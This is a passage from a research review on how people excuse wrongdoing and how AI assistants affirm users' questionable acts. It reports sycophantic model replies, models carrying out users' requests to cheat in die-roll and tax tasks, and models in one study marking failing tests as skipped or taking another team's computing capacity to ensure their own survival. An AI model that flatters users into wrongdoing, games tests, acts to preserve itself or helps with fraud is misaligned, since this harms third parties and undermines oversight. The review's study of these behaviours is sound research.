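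Excuses are also hard to measure. Ljubicic (2018) reports in *Who Assuages Feelings of Guilt* that Agnew himself raised this objection to the theory. Agnew's violence questions dealt mainly with the denial of the victim. A boy who agrees that some people deserve a beating may accept a rule against violence and be making an exception to it, or he may sincerely believe that hitting back is right. He is neutralizing only in the first case, but he would give the same answer in both. Maruna and Copes add that the techniques overlap, which Kaptein and van Helvoort cite as a possible reason for the inconsistent findings.

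Research on moral disengagement gives a better idea of the size of the relationship, because many studies have used similar questionnaires. Gini, Pozzoli and Hymel (2014), in *Moral Disengagement Among Children and Youth*, pooled 27 samples with 17,776 participants aged 8 to 18. The average correlation between moral disengagement and aggressive behaviour was 0.28. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance that the two measures have in common, so here:

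0.28² = 0.078, or about 8%

The other 92% of the variation in aggression between young people is related to other things, including measurement error. If both scores follow a normal distribution, about 59% of children above the median in disengagement are also above the median in aggression, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The relationship is real but modest, and it would be the same size if aggressive children started making excuses after hurting someone.

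### Lying about a die roll

Experiments avoid the problem of order because the researcher decides who gets the excuse and when. In *Justified ethicality*, Shalvi, Dana and colleagues (2011) had each participant shake a die under a cup, look at it through a hole and report the number. Higher numbers paid more. Nobody else could see the roll, so participants knew they could not be caught. The researchers could not tell who lied, but they could compare a group's reports with what honest rolls would produce.

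In *What Provides Justification for Cheating* (Bassarak, Leib and colleagues, 2017), participants who rolled a die only once gave reports that looked like the results of honest rolls. This supports the premise that self-sanctions restrain people, because a purely selfish person would have claimed a six at no risk. However, guilt may not be the only thing that held these participants back. A participant who reports a six might worry that the experimenter will suspect her, even if the experimenter can prove nothing.

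Other participants rolled three times, supposedly to check that the die was fair, with instructions to report only the first roll. Their reports looked like the highest of three rolls. The difference between the two patterns is large:

| | One honest roll | Highest of three rolls |
|---|---|---|
| Average number | 3.5 | 4.96 |
| Chance of a six | 17% | 42% |

Shalvi and colleagues think that seeing a higher number on a later roll gave people a justification. Someone who rolled a two and then a five could tell herself that she had rolled a five, and that it might easily have come first. Reporting the five would still be a lie, but a smaller one than claiming a six she had never seen. In further tests, people judged a lie less unethical when the liar had seen the number she reported.

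No one told the participants that lying was acceptable, so they had to turn the extra rolls into an excuse themselves. The extra rolls may also have caused some participants to misremember which number came first, and given others the idea of lying by showing them a better number.

Bassarak and colleagues then tested whether people have to roll the better number themselves to justify a lie with it. They asked 181 students at the University of Göttingen to report the first of three die rolls, for a payment of between €1 and €6. One group made all three rolls. The other two groups saw two later rolls by another participant, who used the student's die in one group and their own die in the other. All three groups lied to about the same extent, so it seems that people can also justify a lie with a number that someone else rolled.

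The evidence for that conclusion is limited. Everyone in the follow-up saw three rolls, so Bassarak and colleagues had no single-roll group and could not retest whether extra rolls increase lying. They also calculated that a study of this size had only a 66% chance of detecting a small to medium difference, so it may have missed a real difference between the groups.

Research on dishonesty has replicated poorly, which is a reason for caution about a result that rests mainly on one paper. Mazar, Amir and Ariely reported in *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (2008) that students cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, which suggested that reminding people of their standards restrains them. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues repeated the experiment in many laboratories in 2018 and found no such reduction. In 2021, the journal PNAS retracted a 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar and colleagues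 about signing an honesty pledge at the top of a form, after other researchers found signs of fabricated data.

The 2011 die-roll experiment comes from a different group and does not depend on either paper. But a related claim from one of its researchers has failed to replicate. *Honesty Requires Time (and Lack of Justifications)* (Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer, 2012) reported that people without a justification lied more under time pressure. *Does Honesty Require Time?* (Van der Cruyssen and colleagues, 2020) repeated the relevant experiment twice and did not find the effect.

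### Choosing not to know

The best-supported evidence about excuses comes from an experiment in which people could avoid learning how their choice would affect someone else. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), a participant chose between option A, which paid her $6, and option B, which paid her $5. In the basic version, she could see that another participant would get $1 under A and $5 under B, so giving up $1 would get him $4 more.

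In another version, she knew her own payments but not his. Either A gave him $1 and B gave him $5, or the other way round, and she could find out which for free by clicking a button. Many participants did not click, and participants as a group behaved more selfishly than in the basic version. Someone who wanted to be fair would have clicked and then behaved as people did in the basic version.

The excuse works because the selfish option is not obviously unfair to someone who hasn't looked. If both possibilities are equally likely, the other person can expect an average of $3 from either option, and A pays the chooser a dollar more. The chooser can defend picking A on the information she has, but she can't easily defend her failure to get more. Dana, Weber and Kuang also tried versions that made it unclear to the other participant what had caused the outcome, and people again became less generous.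 They concluded that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, either to themselves or to others.

The words "or to others" leave open whether the excuse reduces guilt or only embarrassment. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the experiment with a double-blind procedure and controls for some alternative explanations, and confirmed the original result. The double-blind procedure makes it harder to attribute the result to participants' concern for the experimenter's opinion.

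Many others have since used the same design. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 comparisons covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. Vu's *Combatting Willful Ignorance* reports that, across these comparisons, 55% of people chose the generous option when they were told the consequences. When they could choose whether to know, 40% stayed ignorant and only 39% of the whole group chose generously. Being able to avoid knowing therefore reduced generous choices by 16 percentage points, or more than a quarter.

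People may skip the button out of confusion or boredom rather than to preserve an excuse. Vu and colleagues found that people who chose to learn the consequences were more generous than people who received the same information automatically. This suggests that some people behave generously when they have to know, but avoid knowing when they can. The same difference would also appear if careless participants tended to be selfish, so the comparison supports the excuse explanation without proving it.

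Serra Garcia and Szech (2019) provide evidence that is harder to attribute to carelessness. They gave participants a sealed envelope containing morally relevant information and varied the price of leaving it closed. On average, people paid to keep it closed. When the information concerned only their own interests, most people paid to learn it instead. A bored or confused participant has no reason to pay to avoid information, let alone to do so only when it is morally relevant.

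These experiments support the view that an available excuse can cause selfish behaviour, but only for one excuse, "I didn't know", which in Bandura's terms is a way of disregarding the consequences. Participants also had to supply the excuse themselves, much like an employee who claims her dinner on expenses without ever opening the policy. She may respond differently to an argument from someone else, such as a colleague telling her that the firm can afford it.

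### Excuses that someone else supplies

An early experiment on outside influence was *Disinhibition of Aggression Through Diffusion of Responsibility and Dehumanization of Victims* (1975). Bandura, Underwood and Fromson asked students to supervise groups of decision-makers and punish bad decisions with electric shocks of whatever strength the students chose. Before they began, some students overheard a flattering description of the people they would punish, some overheard a degrading one, and some heard neither. To vary responsibility, the researchers led some students to believe that they alone set the strength of the shock, and others to believe that the group would receive the average of several supervisors' choices.

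Students gave stronger shocks when they had heard the victims described in degrading terms and when they shared responsibility. The degrading description had the larger effect. Students who had heard it also offered more justifications for their punishments, and those who justified more punished more severely. In this experiment, someone else gave students material for an excuse before they acted, and their behaviour changed.

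It is less clear that the description worked as an excuse. A student who hears that certain people are rotten may conclude that they deserve harsh treatment, which changes her view of the facts without suspending her standards. She may also take the remark as a hint about what the experimenter wants. Webber (2014), introducing his own experiments on dehumanization and the killing of insects, argues that weaknesses in the earlier studies leave doubt about whether dehumanization causes the behaviour. Shared responsibility was a fact about how the punishment worked, not an argument from someone else.

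*The asymmetric effect of narratives on prosocial behavior* (Hillenbrand and Verrina, 2022) comes much closer to testing the effect of an excuse on its own. In the main experiments, each participant divided ten points, worth real money, between herself and an anonymous stranger. All participants first saw a graph of how people had divided the points in earlier experiments, with peaks at giving nothing and giving half. Some then read two comments from earlier participants who justified giving nothing, some read two comments in favour of an equal split, and the rest read none. Independent raters had picked the most convincing comments on each side.

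An excuse often tells people how others behave as well as why a selfish act is acceptable, and either could affect them. Because the graph showed everyone the same distribution of others' behavior, a difference between the groups should come from the reasons themselves.

The researchers ran the experiment in a laboratory with 282 people and online with 689. The average amounts given, out of ten points, were:

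| Experiment | No comments | Excuses for giving nothing | Reasons to split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 2.76 | 2.78 | 3.23 |
| Online | 3.28 | 3.20 | 3.99 |

The excuses had almost no effect on average giving. Participants did respond to what they read, since the reasons to share raised giving by 17% in the laboratory and 22% online, although the laboratory difference was only marginally significant. But the excuses did affect judgments in a separate experiment, where people who read one considered keeping everything more appropriate and an equal split less so.

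Hillenbrand and Verrina suggest that people did not want to look easily led. In another of their experiments, observers thought better of someone who acted selfishly after reading an excuse than of someone who did so without one, but they also considered the excuse's reader easier to influence, an undesirable trait. People who care enough about this may resist an excuse they half accept. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after their prediction had failed, so it needs a separate test.

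Another explanation is that the excuses came too late to add anything. Everyone had already seen on the graph that many people give nothing, which is a good excuse, and anyone who wanted to keep the money could also think of a reason without help. In an experiment by Andreoni and Rao (2011), which Hillenbrand and Verrina mention, giving fell when only the person dividing the money could send a message, perhaps because writing to the recipient gave her a chance to justify herself. That would fit the idea that people are moved more by excuses they come up with themselves, but sending a message differs from reading one in several other ways.

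The averages may also hide an effect on people who accept the rule, who are the only people the theory is about. Several days before dividing the points, participants had made choices that measured how much weight they gave to other people's earnings. Hillenbrand and Verrina called those who gave considerable weight to others' earnings prosocial. Prosocial participants who read excuses gave less in both experiments (3.33 points rather than 3.93 in the laboratory, and 3.73 rather than 3.95 online), but neither difference was statistically significant. The share who split the points equally also fell, from 60% to 48% in the laboratory and from 61% to 51% online, though the online fall was only marginally significant.

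Among selfish participants in the laboratory, the excuses seemed to backfire. They gave an average of 0.62 points without comments and 1.83 after reading excuses, which cancelled out the drop among prosocial participants. *The differential effect of narratives prosocial behavior* (Hillenbrand and Verrina, 2018), an earlier version of the paper based on the laboratory work, presented the opposite reactions of the two types as a main finding. The larger online experiment found little difference among selfish participants, with averages of 1.83 and 1.91, so the backfiring was probably a chance result or specific to the laboratory. The smaller drop among prosocial participants appeared in both experiments and may be real.

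The second premise is therefore well supported for excuses that people find in their own situation. When people can easily remain ignorant, a substantial minority do, and generosity falls. The evidence is weaker for spoken or written excuses that someone else supplies before the act. Such an excuse can make a selfish act seem more acceptable, but the most direct test found no overall change in what people did. That result is consistent with either a small effect on people who care about the rule or no effect at all.

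Hillenbrand and Verrina's participants read unsolicited, general comments by strangers about a small sum of money. An employee who describes her own dinner to an AI assistant, by contrast, is looking for an excuse and gets one written for her case. It may persuade her more because it fits, or less because she knows that she went looking for it.

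## Excuses in assistants' answers and how often they appear

GPT-4o gave several excuses in one sentence when it cleared the user who had left rubbish bags in a park without bins. Cheng and colleagues quote the full reply in their preprint. The table labels the parts of the reply.

| Words in the reply | Excusing move |
|---|---|
| "Your intention [...] is commendable" | Moral justification, because a good purpose takes the place of the act |
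| "clean up after yourselves" | Euphemistic labelling, because the group left its rubbish behind |
| "it's unfortunate that the park did not provide trash bins" | Denial of responsibility, because circumstances now explain the act |
| "typically expected to be available in public parks" | Attribution of blame, because the park now looks like the party that broke a rule |

Part of the excuse in GPT-4o's answer came from the user. The user had already written that the group "searched everywhere" for bins, which is close to a plea of necessity. GPT-4o added the praise and the suggestion that the park was at fault. It also left out the harm, whereas the Reddit reader who condemned the user mentioned that rubbish bins attract vermin.

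A shorter reply can excuse behavior mostly through euphemism. Another user planned to make someone wait for a video call, for an unspecified time and without explanation. GPT-5 answered "It's okay to set that boundary" and offered ways to phrase it, while Google's Gemini called the same plan passive-aggressive and potentially hurtful. The word "boundary" makes keeping someone waiting on purpose sound like self-protection. But the models saw only one sentence with no context, and "boundary" would have been the right word if the caller had been harassing the user.

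A third user had announced a pregnancy to their parents at a family Christmas hosted by the user's brother, whose wife had miscarried three weeks earlier. The wife found out and cried for the rest of the day. GPT-4o told the user that emotions can be "complex and unpredictable", which makes her distress look like something nobody could have foreseen. It added that the user had acted "as cautiously as possible" and "should not feel guilty for wanting to celebrate". The complaint was about the time and place of the announcement, so GPT-4o excused the user for a wish that nobody had objected to.

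GPT-4o also distorted the facts of a minor dispute about a food delivery. A new mother had put up signs telling couriers not to knock, then complained when a driver left her meal at the door without knocking. The model praised her for taking "reasonable steps to communicate your preference for deliveries", although her signs had communicated the opposite of what she wanted. None of these replies uses advantageous comparison.

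### How the affirmation rate works

Researchers choose such examples to illustrate a point, so the examples don't show how common excuses are. The largest relevant count comes from study 1 of the *Science* paper by Cheng and colleagues. Between March and August 2025, they tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on three sets of prompts, so all the models are now more than a year old.

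| Prompts | Number | Average rate for models | Rate for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| General advice questions | 3,027 | 87% | 39% |
| Reddit posts whose authors readers condemned | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Statements of problematic actions | 6,560 | 47% | Not measured |

The percentages are action endorsement rates. For the advice questions and the problematic actions, GPT-4o acted as a judge and gave each answer one of four labels. An answer could explicitly affirm what the user did, explicitly decline to affirm it, affirm it implicitly by helping without comment, or be neutral or irrelevant. The rate uses only the explicit answers:

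action endorsement rate = affirming answers ÷ (affirming answers + non-affirming answers)

Cheng and colleagues checked the judge against two trained students, who labelled 800 answers. The students agreed with each other in 84% of cases when choosing between explicit affirmation and non-affirmation, but in only 49% when choosing among all four labels. Most of their disagreements were about whether an answer was implicitly affirming or neutral. These disagreements don't affect the rate, which excludes both labels.

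For the Reddit posts, which came from "Am I the Asshole", the researchers told each model to output only "YTA" (you're the asshole) or "NTA" (not the asshole), and counted "NTA" as affirmation. When they let the models answer freely and used the GPT-4o judge, the average affirmation rate rose from 51% to 56%.

The problematic actions are single sentences that were extracted from a Reddit advice forum. Examples include a plan to lie about having sent some documents earlier and getting them back in the post, and an account of pasting a former supervisor's signature onto work for a university. Without their context, some of the sentences are hard to interpret. In the full version of the signature example, the writer says that they "stupidly thought" they could do it, so an answer could affirm either the forgery or the regret. Two student annotators checked a sample of 388 statements. One judged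 that 85% of them described actions that would be harmful to affirm, and the other judged that 97% did.

### What the percentages show

The paper's headline figure, that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, is a gap in percentage points, so "49% more often" understates the difference. On the advice questions, people affirmed 39% of the time, while the per-model rates in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues average 87%, which is 48 points higher and more than twice the human rate. A 49% relative increase would bring the models' rate to only about 58%. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* (2026), a press account, repeats the phrase but correctly reports the chart's gaps in percentage points, with Meta's Llama-17B 55 points above people and Mistral-7B 38 points above them.

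The rate leaves out most answers, however. The preprint lists how many of each model's answers the judge excluded, so it is possible to work out what share of all the answers to the advice questions took each position:

| Position taken | People | Average of the 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly affirmed the action | 12% | 25% |
| Explicitly declined to affirm it | 19% | 3% |
| Implicit or neutral, so excluded | 68% | 72% |

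Models still affirmed about twice as often as people on this count, although Mistral-7B affirmed slightly less often than people and Qwen about as often. The difference in objections was larger, with people objecting in about one answer in five and models in about one in thirty. So a user who takes a doubtful plan to an assistant is more likely to go without a warning than to get outright approval.

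For the problematic actions, the judge excluded 77% of answers on average, so the 47% rate means that models explicitly affirmed the action in only about 10% of all answers. The exclusions can even reverse a comparison between models. GPT-5 affirmed the action in 4% of all answers and Claude in 8%, but GPT-5's rate is 57% and Claude's is 29%, because GPT-5 took an explicit position in only 8% of its answers.

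Cheng and colleagues defend the exclusions as conservative, since helping someone without comment can also reassure them. They report that models still affirm users much more often than people do on the advice questions when implicit affirmation is counted. A narrower objection is that the 47% figure covers only answers that take a side, and readers can easily mistake it for the share of all answers that approve of harmful conduct.

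The human baseline for Reddit is 0% because Cheng and colleagues kept only posts whose top comment condemned the poster. A different group of readers would surely have cleared some of these posters, especially in close cases. The researchers say that their conclusion holds when they use judgements from paid online workers instead.

The average of 51% is also weak evidence of leniency, because choosing between the two verdicts at random would clear 50% of the authors. Rates differ widely between models, and The Decoder reports a range from 18% for Gemini to 76% for DeepSeek and 79% for Qwen. DeepSeek and Qwen were clearly lenient on these posts, but telling leniency from poor judgement also requires knowing how often a model clears authors whom readers cleared.

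Affirming an act is also different from giving a neutralization. If the employee asks about claiming her £90 dinner and the assistant answers, "Go ahead and submit it," it affirms the claim but gives her no reason to think it acceptable. If the assistant answers, "You shouldn't claim it, but a firm that size will never notice," the judge would probably count that as non-affirming, although it contains a denial of injury. In the main Reddit test, the models could output only a verdict, so none of the answers behind the 51% contained an excuse.

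About a quarter of the problematic statements concern self-harm, health risks or addiction, which usually endanger the user rather than someone else. Affirming these statements may be dangerous, but it doesn't excuse a wrong done to another person. Study 1 therefore shows how often models affirm what a user has done or plans to do, but not how often they offer an excuse for it.

### Models that side with both parties

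The ELEPHANT benchmark looks more closely at how models protect a user's self-image. In its early version, Cheng and colleagues start from the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of "face", the positive image of themselves that people try to maintain in front of others. An assistant can protect a user's face by praising her, or by avoiding anything that would correct or impose on her. The researchers tested eight models and compared them with people who had answered the same advice questions:

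| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring the user emotionally | 76% | 22% |
| Using indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggesting only ways to cope or reflect | 53% | 17% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 90% | 60% |

Most of this is politeness rather than excuse-making. Accepting the user's framing is the most relevant of the four behaviours because it lets an assistant adopt an excuse without arguing for it. If the employee asks how to word the claim for her "client dinner" and the assistant helps, it has accepted that her friend was a client. People also accepted the framing in 60% of their answers, presumably because most questions contain nothing to challenge.

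The early version also includes 4,000 Reddit posts. Readers judged the poster to be in the wrong in half of them and not in the wrong in the other half. On average, the models cleared the poster in 42% of the cases where readers had condemned them, with individual models ranging from 18% to 65%.

A later test in ELEPHANT presents the same conflict from each side in turn. Its main result, reported in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), was that models affirmed both sides in nearly half of the cases. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* treats this as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation. The Reddit comparison depends on the crowd being right, but this test avoids that weakness by comparing each model's answers with one another.

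Of these measurements, this one comes closest to showing that an assistant would have supported the user whether or not the user deserved it. If a coin toss decided each verdict, both sides would be cleared only a quarter of the time. Reddit has a separate verdict, "no assholes here", for quarrels in which nobody is at fault. A test that offered this option could help show how often assistants cleared both sides because they judged neither to be at fault.

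Flattery may not be the only reason for the result. Readers of the forum clear most people who post there, so a model that has learned from Reddit might favour the narrator because readers usually do. Whatever the cause, both people in the quarrel can come away believing that an impartial adviser took their side. A developer, though, would need to correct a learned bias towards narrators as well as a habit of pleasing users.

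### The effect of wording and question format

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested whether authors who insist on their innocence get kinder verdicts, as they should if models simply agree with users. They used 2,939 posts from early 2025 and four models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. They had another model make small changes to each post while keeping the conflict the same, then compared the verdicts. Adding a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" raised the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

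One narrator had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. Three of the four models first answered that nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a claim of innocence but left his actions unchanged, three models blamed him, and Claude called him "paternalistic". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as a reason for suspicion.

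The result is weaker evidence against sycophancy than it first appears, because the average shift was small and the added line is a denial that offers no excuse. Among the changes meant to help the narrator, the most effective was a line about the other person's past conduct, such as "They've done this kind of thing before". This line is much closer to a neutralization because it blames the victim. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out that it could also be relevant evidence, so a model that changes its verdict in response may be reasoning properly.

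The format of the question had a much larger effect. On a balanced sample of 1,200 texts, models blamed only the narrator in 38.2% of cases when they had to choose a verdict before explaining it. When they received the story without instructions, the share fell to 9.2%. Many of these answers gave support and practical advice instead of a judgement, and 21% of the answers to unaltered posts contained no verdict. When the format changed, 1,715 verdicts moved from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and 395 moved the other way.

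People who confide in an assistant rarely ask it to choose from a list of verdicts, so tests that require it to choose one may overstate how often users are told they were wrong. In the free-text check by Cheng and colleagues, the rate rose by only five points, but it excludes answers that take no explicit position, so it doesn't necessarily contradict this. Much of the blame missing from free conversation is probably replaced by answers that don't judge the user, which withhold criticism without offering an excuse.

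The free-text figures depend on a classifier that sorted the answers into verdicts. Two human annotators agreed with each other on the exact verdict for 66% of a sample, and for 89% when they decided only whether an answer blamed the narrator. The broad shift away from blame is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Moral explanations that do not fit the choice

An assistant can give principled-sounding reasons that did not determine its verdict. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined more than 600 answers by 13 models to six moral dilemmas, including whether to steal food and whether to break a promise. They classified the reasoning using psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. In the lowest stages people reason from punishment and self-interest, in the middle ones from social expectations and rules, and in the highest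 from abstract principles.

The models reasoned from abstract principles in 86% of answers, compared with about 20% in the reference figures for people. This varied little between dilemmas or ways of asking. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught the models to sound like mature moral thinkers without the development that normally lies behind such language.

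The stage of each model's reasoning was associated with the stage its choice seemed to fit, with a Cramér's V of 0.61, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. However, some models regularly gave high-minded reasons for choices more typical of the middle stages. This gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in large models trained for step-by-step reasoning.

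This mismatch is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not actions. A person can defend keeping a promise by appealing to fear, respect for rules or principle, so the choice alone doesn't reveal a stage. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, and no user was asking about their own conduct. The finding that the style is uniform is more secure. If a model uses the same elevated language for a stolen loaf and a runaway trolley, the employee can learn little from that language about whether her claim is defensible, though it may make an excuse more impressive.

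### Models' excuses for their own shortcuts

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* comes closest to counting neutralizations directly, but it covers excuses that models gave for themselves. Criminology researchers gave seven models work dilemmas with an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing software test as skipped. Answering as themselves, the models chose the shortcut once in 700 answers. When the prompt told them to assume human impulses such as stress and a drive for self-preservation, they chose it 64 times in 700.

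Two models from different companies then coded the answers for techniques of neutralization. Among the three models that took shortcuts, answers that chose a shortcut averaged 3.23 techniques, and honest answers averaged 0.02. Denial of responsibility appeared in 98% of the shortcut answers and the defence of necessity in 94%. Postponement and denial of injury each appeared in 44%, and condemnation of the condemners in 31%.

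Qwen defended skipping a test with "It's one rare edge case. I'll fix it later." DeepSeek justified taking computing capacity reserved for another team by writing that "a one-day delay seems minor compared to my own survival." The researchers coded DeepSeek's excuse as denial of injury and necessity, but it also fits Bandura's advantageous comparison.

These figures cover excuses the models made for their own conduct, so they don't measure how often assistants excuse their users. The prompts also supplied much of the material for the excuses. A model told that it feels stress and faces shutdown can hardly explain a shortcut without mentioning the pressure, and mentioning it is enough to count as denial of responsibility. Nearly all the shortcuts came from answers in which the models were imitating human impulses, so the excuses may show how well the models know human excuse-making rather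 than how they usually defend themselves.

The coding method is still useful. A doctoral student coded 141 of the answers without seeing the automated codes and agreed with them on 98% of decisions about individual techniques. Part of that agreement was easy to reach because most techniques are absent from most answers, but agreement stayed high after a correction for chance. Researchers could apply a similar codebook to answers about users' conduct and count the excuses that the action endorsement rate misses.

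### Why training favours affirmation

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it to give answers people prefer. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare answers, and a separate model learns to predict their preferences. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that this model scores highly. If people tend to prefer hearing that they were right, this process rewards affirmation even when nobody intends it.

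The people who rate an answer are often not the people it harms. An employee may give a thumbs-up to an answer that approves her expense claim, but her employer doesn't get to rate it. The sister-in-law at Christmas doesn't get to rate the reply about the pregnancy either.

There is evidence for each part of this explanation. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated affirming replies higher than disapproving ones. In ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues found that the preference datasets that developers use in training also rewarded socially sycophantic answers. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and according to The Decoder, the company admitted that it had relied too heavily on short-term user feedback. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, said that developers deliberately trained models to flatter after users reacted badly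 to honest assessments of their personalities.

Measuring how much of the affirmation comes from training on user approval would require training otherwise identical models with and without it, which none of this work does. The spread from 18% to 79% on the Reddit posts suggests that developers' other choices matter a great deal. People who answered the same advice questions objected about six times as often as the models, though they too had only the user's side of the story. This weakens the competing explanation that models are reasonably giving the user the benefit of the doubt because they have heard only one side.

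## Shifting responsibility onto the assistant

An employee who files a false expense claim after consulting an assistant can use its answer in two ways. If it told her that the firm would never miss £90, she can repeat that reason without mentioning the assistant. She can also blame the assistant for telling her to go ahead. This excuse works only if she mentions the assistant, but it needs no argument, so an answer that says only "Go ahead and submit it" is enough.

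People can shift responsibility onto an assistant in at least three ways. "It advised me" is displacement of responsibility, in which the assistant takes the place of an authority. "We did it together" is diffusion of responsibility, because the employee and the assistant drafted the claim together and neither seems to be its author. "I only set a goal" works by keeping her request vague. For example, she might tell an assistant with access to the expenses system to get back as much money as possible, and never check what it files. An assistant thus lets anyone act like the evasive superiors in Bandura's account of displacement. In *Bad machines corrupt good morals*, Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan discuss AI systems as advisers, partners and delegates, and the three excuses fit these roles.

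### Cheating through a machine

The best evidence on delegation comes from *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), a *Nature* paper with 13 experiments. In the first main study, 597 Americans watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one to six cents for each, depending on the number reported. One group reported the numbers themselves. The other groups had a simple program report for them, and each group instructed it in a different way.

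| Who reported | What the participant did | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each number | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Chose what it should report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| A machine learning from examples | Picked a set of honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest reports | About 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

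A second study, with 801 participants, made delegation optional. People who chose to delegate cheated about as much as people who had no choice.

The dial had seven positions, and the researchers counted only "maximize accuracy" as honest, so someone who picked a position at random would have had a 14% chance of appearing honest. The 85% who cheated therefore include people who moved the dial a single notch. But between a third and a half of participants cheated to the full, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, so they were not choosing at random. The pattern also held when the researchers changed the labels on the dial and when they analysed the reported numbers instead of the three categories.

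In later studies, participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot. By the writers' own account, about 25% of the instructions in the die-roll task asked for some cheating, close to the figure for the rules. Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

They then repeated the comparison with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, and owed the Red Cross 35% of their declared income. On average, the 695 participants in the analysis intended the machine to declare 82.9% of their income and the human 85.0%. The difference is statistically reliable but small.

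People who have to put a dishonest request into words are little more likely to make it to a machine than to a human. The large increases in dishonesty came from interfaces that let people leave the request unspoken. But Köbis and colleagues never gave anyone a dial for instructing a human agent, so they cannot tell whether telling an accountant to maximize profit would have the same effect.

### Agents who are told to cheat

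Köbis and colleagues passed the written instructions on to other people and to language models. The human agents earned a bonus for doing what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money. The press summary reports how often agents fully complied when the writer wanted full cheating:

| Task | Human agents | Machine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Die roll | 42% | 93% |
| Tax game | 26% | 61% |

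Human agents were not always more honest, though. In the tax game, 35% of the humans and 35% of the machines declared the whole income when asked to declare nothing. Another 39% of the humans compromised by declaring part of it, but only 4% of the machines did.

Köbis and colleagues also compared four models on the die-roll task: GPT-4 (June 2023 version), GPT-4o (May 2024 version), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version), and Llama 3.3 (tested in December 2024). Llama carried out 79% of the requests for full cheating, and the other three carried out 98%. These models are now nearly two to more than three years old, so the rates describe an earlier generation of assistants.

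The researchers tried to reduce compliance with three messages. A general message reminded the model that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. A specific message called inaccurate reporting of the die roll a form of dishonesty. A prohibition told the model that it was "not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". Each message appeared either in the system prompt, which contains standing instructions the user does not see, or at the end of the user's message.

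GPT-4 mostly became honest regardless of which message it received or where the message appeared. The three newer models mostly kept cheating unless the prohibition came at the end of the user's message. Across the four models, putting the prohibition there reduced the odds of compliance with requests to cheat by more than 99% in the die-roll task and by 94% in the tax game. In the tax game, the specific message had no detectable effect when it was in the system prompt.

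This result is awkward for anyone designing safeguards. Zoe Rahwan, one of two researchers interviewed in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, points out that a user who intends to cheat is unlikely to forbid it in the same request. An employer could automatically add a prohibition to every expense request, but would first have to work out which kinds of cheating to name.

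An agent's compliance may also help preserve the excuse. A colleague who refuses to file the claim is likely to tell the employee that it is fraud. If an agent files it without comment, she can go on thinking that she only asked for her money back.

### Moral disengagement or deniability

Köbis and colleagues attribute their results to plausible deniability, since a person who turns a dial never has to say how the machine should cheat. They also connect the results to theories of moral disengagement, which is a different explanation because it requires the person cheating to feel less guilt, whereas deniability concerns what other people can prove.

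At the end of the die-roll studies with the three interfaces, participants rated how guilty they felt about their bonus, how responsible they felt for their choices and how much they feared punishment. Participants who wrote instructions also rated their guilt and responsibility. Köbis and colleagues say they found no "clear interpretation" of these answers. Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because participants answered after the act, whereas self-sanctions work before it, and because people who cheated more had more to feel guilty about.

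The die appeared on a screen, so the researchers could see every roll and prove that anyone who typed in a false number had lied. Setting a dial to "maximize profit" is more ambiguous. This difference provides some indirect evidence that deniability explains part of the increase.

Vague instructions cannot easily explain why people were less honest when they gave the machine rules. Telling a machine to report a six whenever the die shows a one is as explicit as lying in person, yet honesty fell from 95% to about 75%, which the researchers had not expected. People may have felt less guilty because the machine did the reporting. They may also have assumed that cheating was allowed, since the researchers had given them a machine that could do it.

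Nils Köbis mentions follow-up work led by Neele Engelmann that helps to separate the possibilities. Explaining how the system worked did not reduce its unethical use, but people were less likely to misuse a setting called "maximize cheating" than one called "maximize profit". If people had relied on not knowing what the machine would do, the explanation should have removed that excuse. The label's effect looks more like euphemistic labelling, because the machine does the same thing under either name.

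People also made little effort to obtain the excuse. Köbis and colleagues predicted that more participants would delegate when the interface was vague, but about half delegated whichever interface they were offered. In the studies with written instructions, 74% said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. By contrast, participants in Serra Garcia and Szech's envelope experiment paid to stay ignorant.

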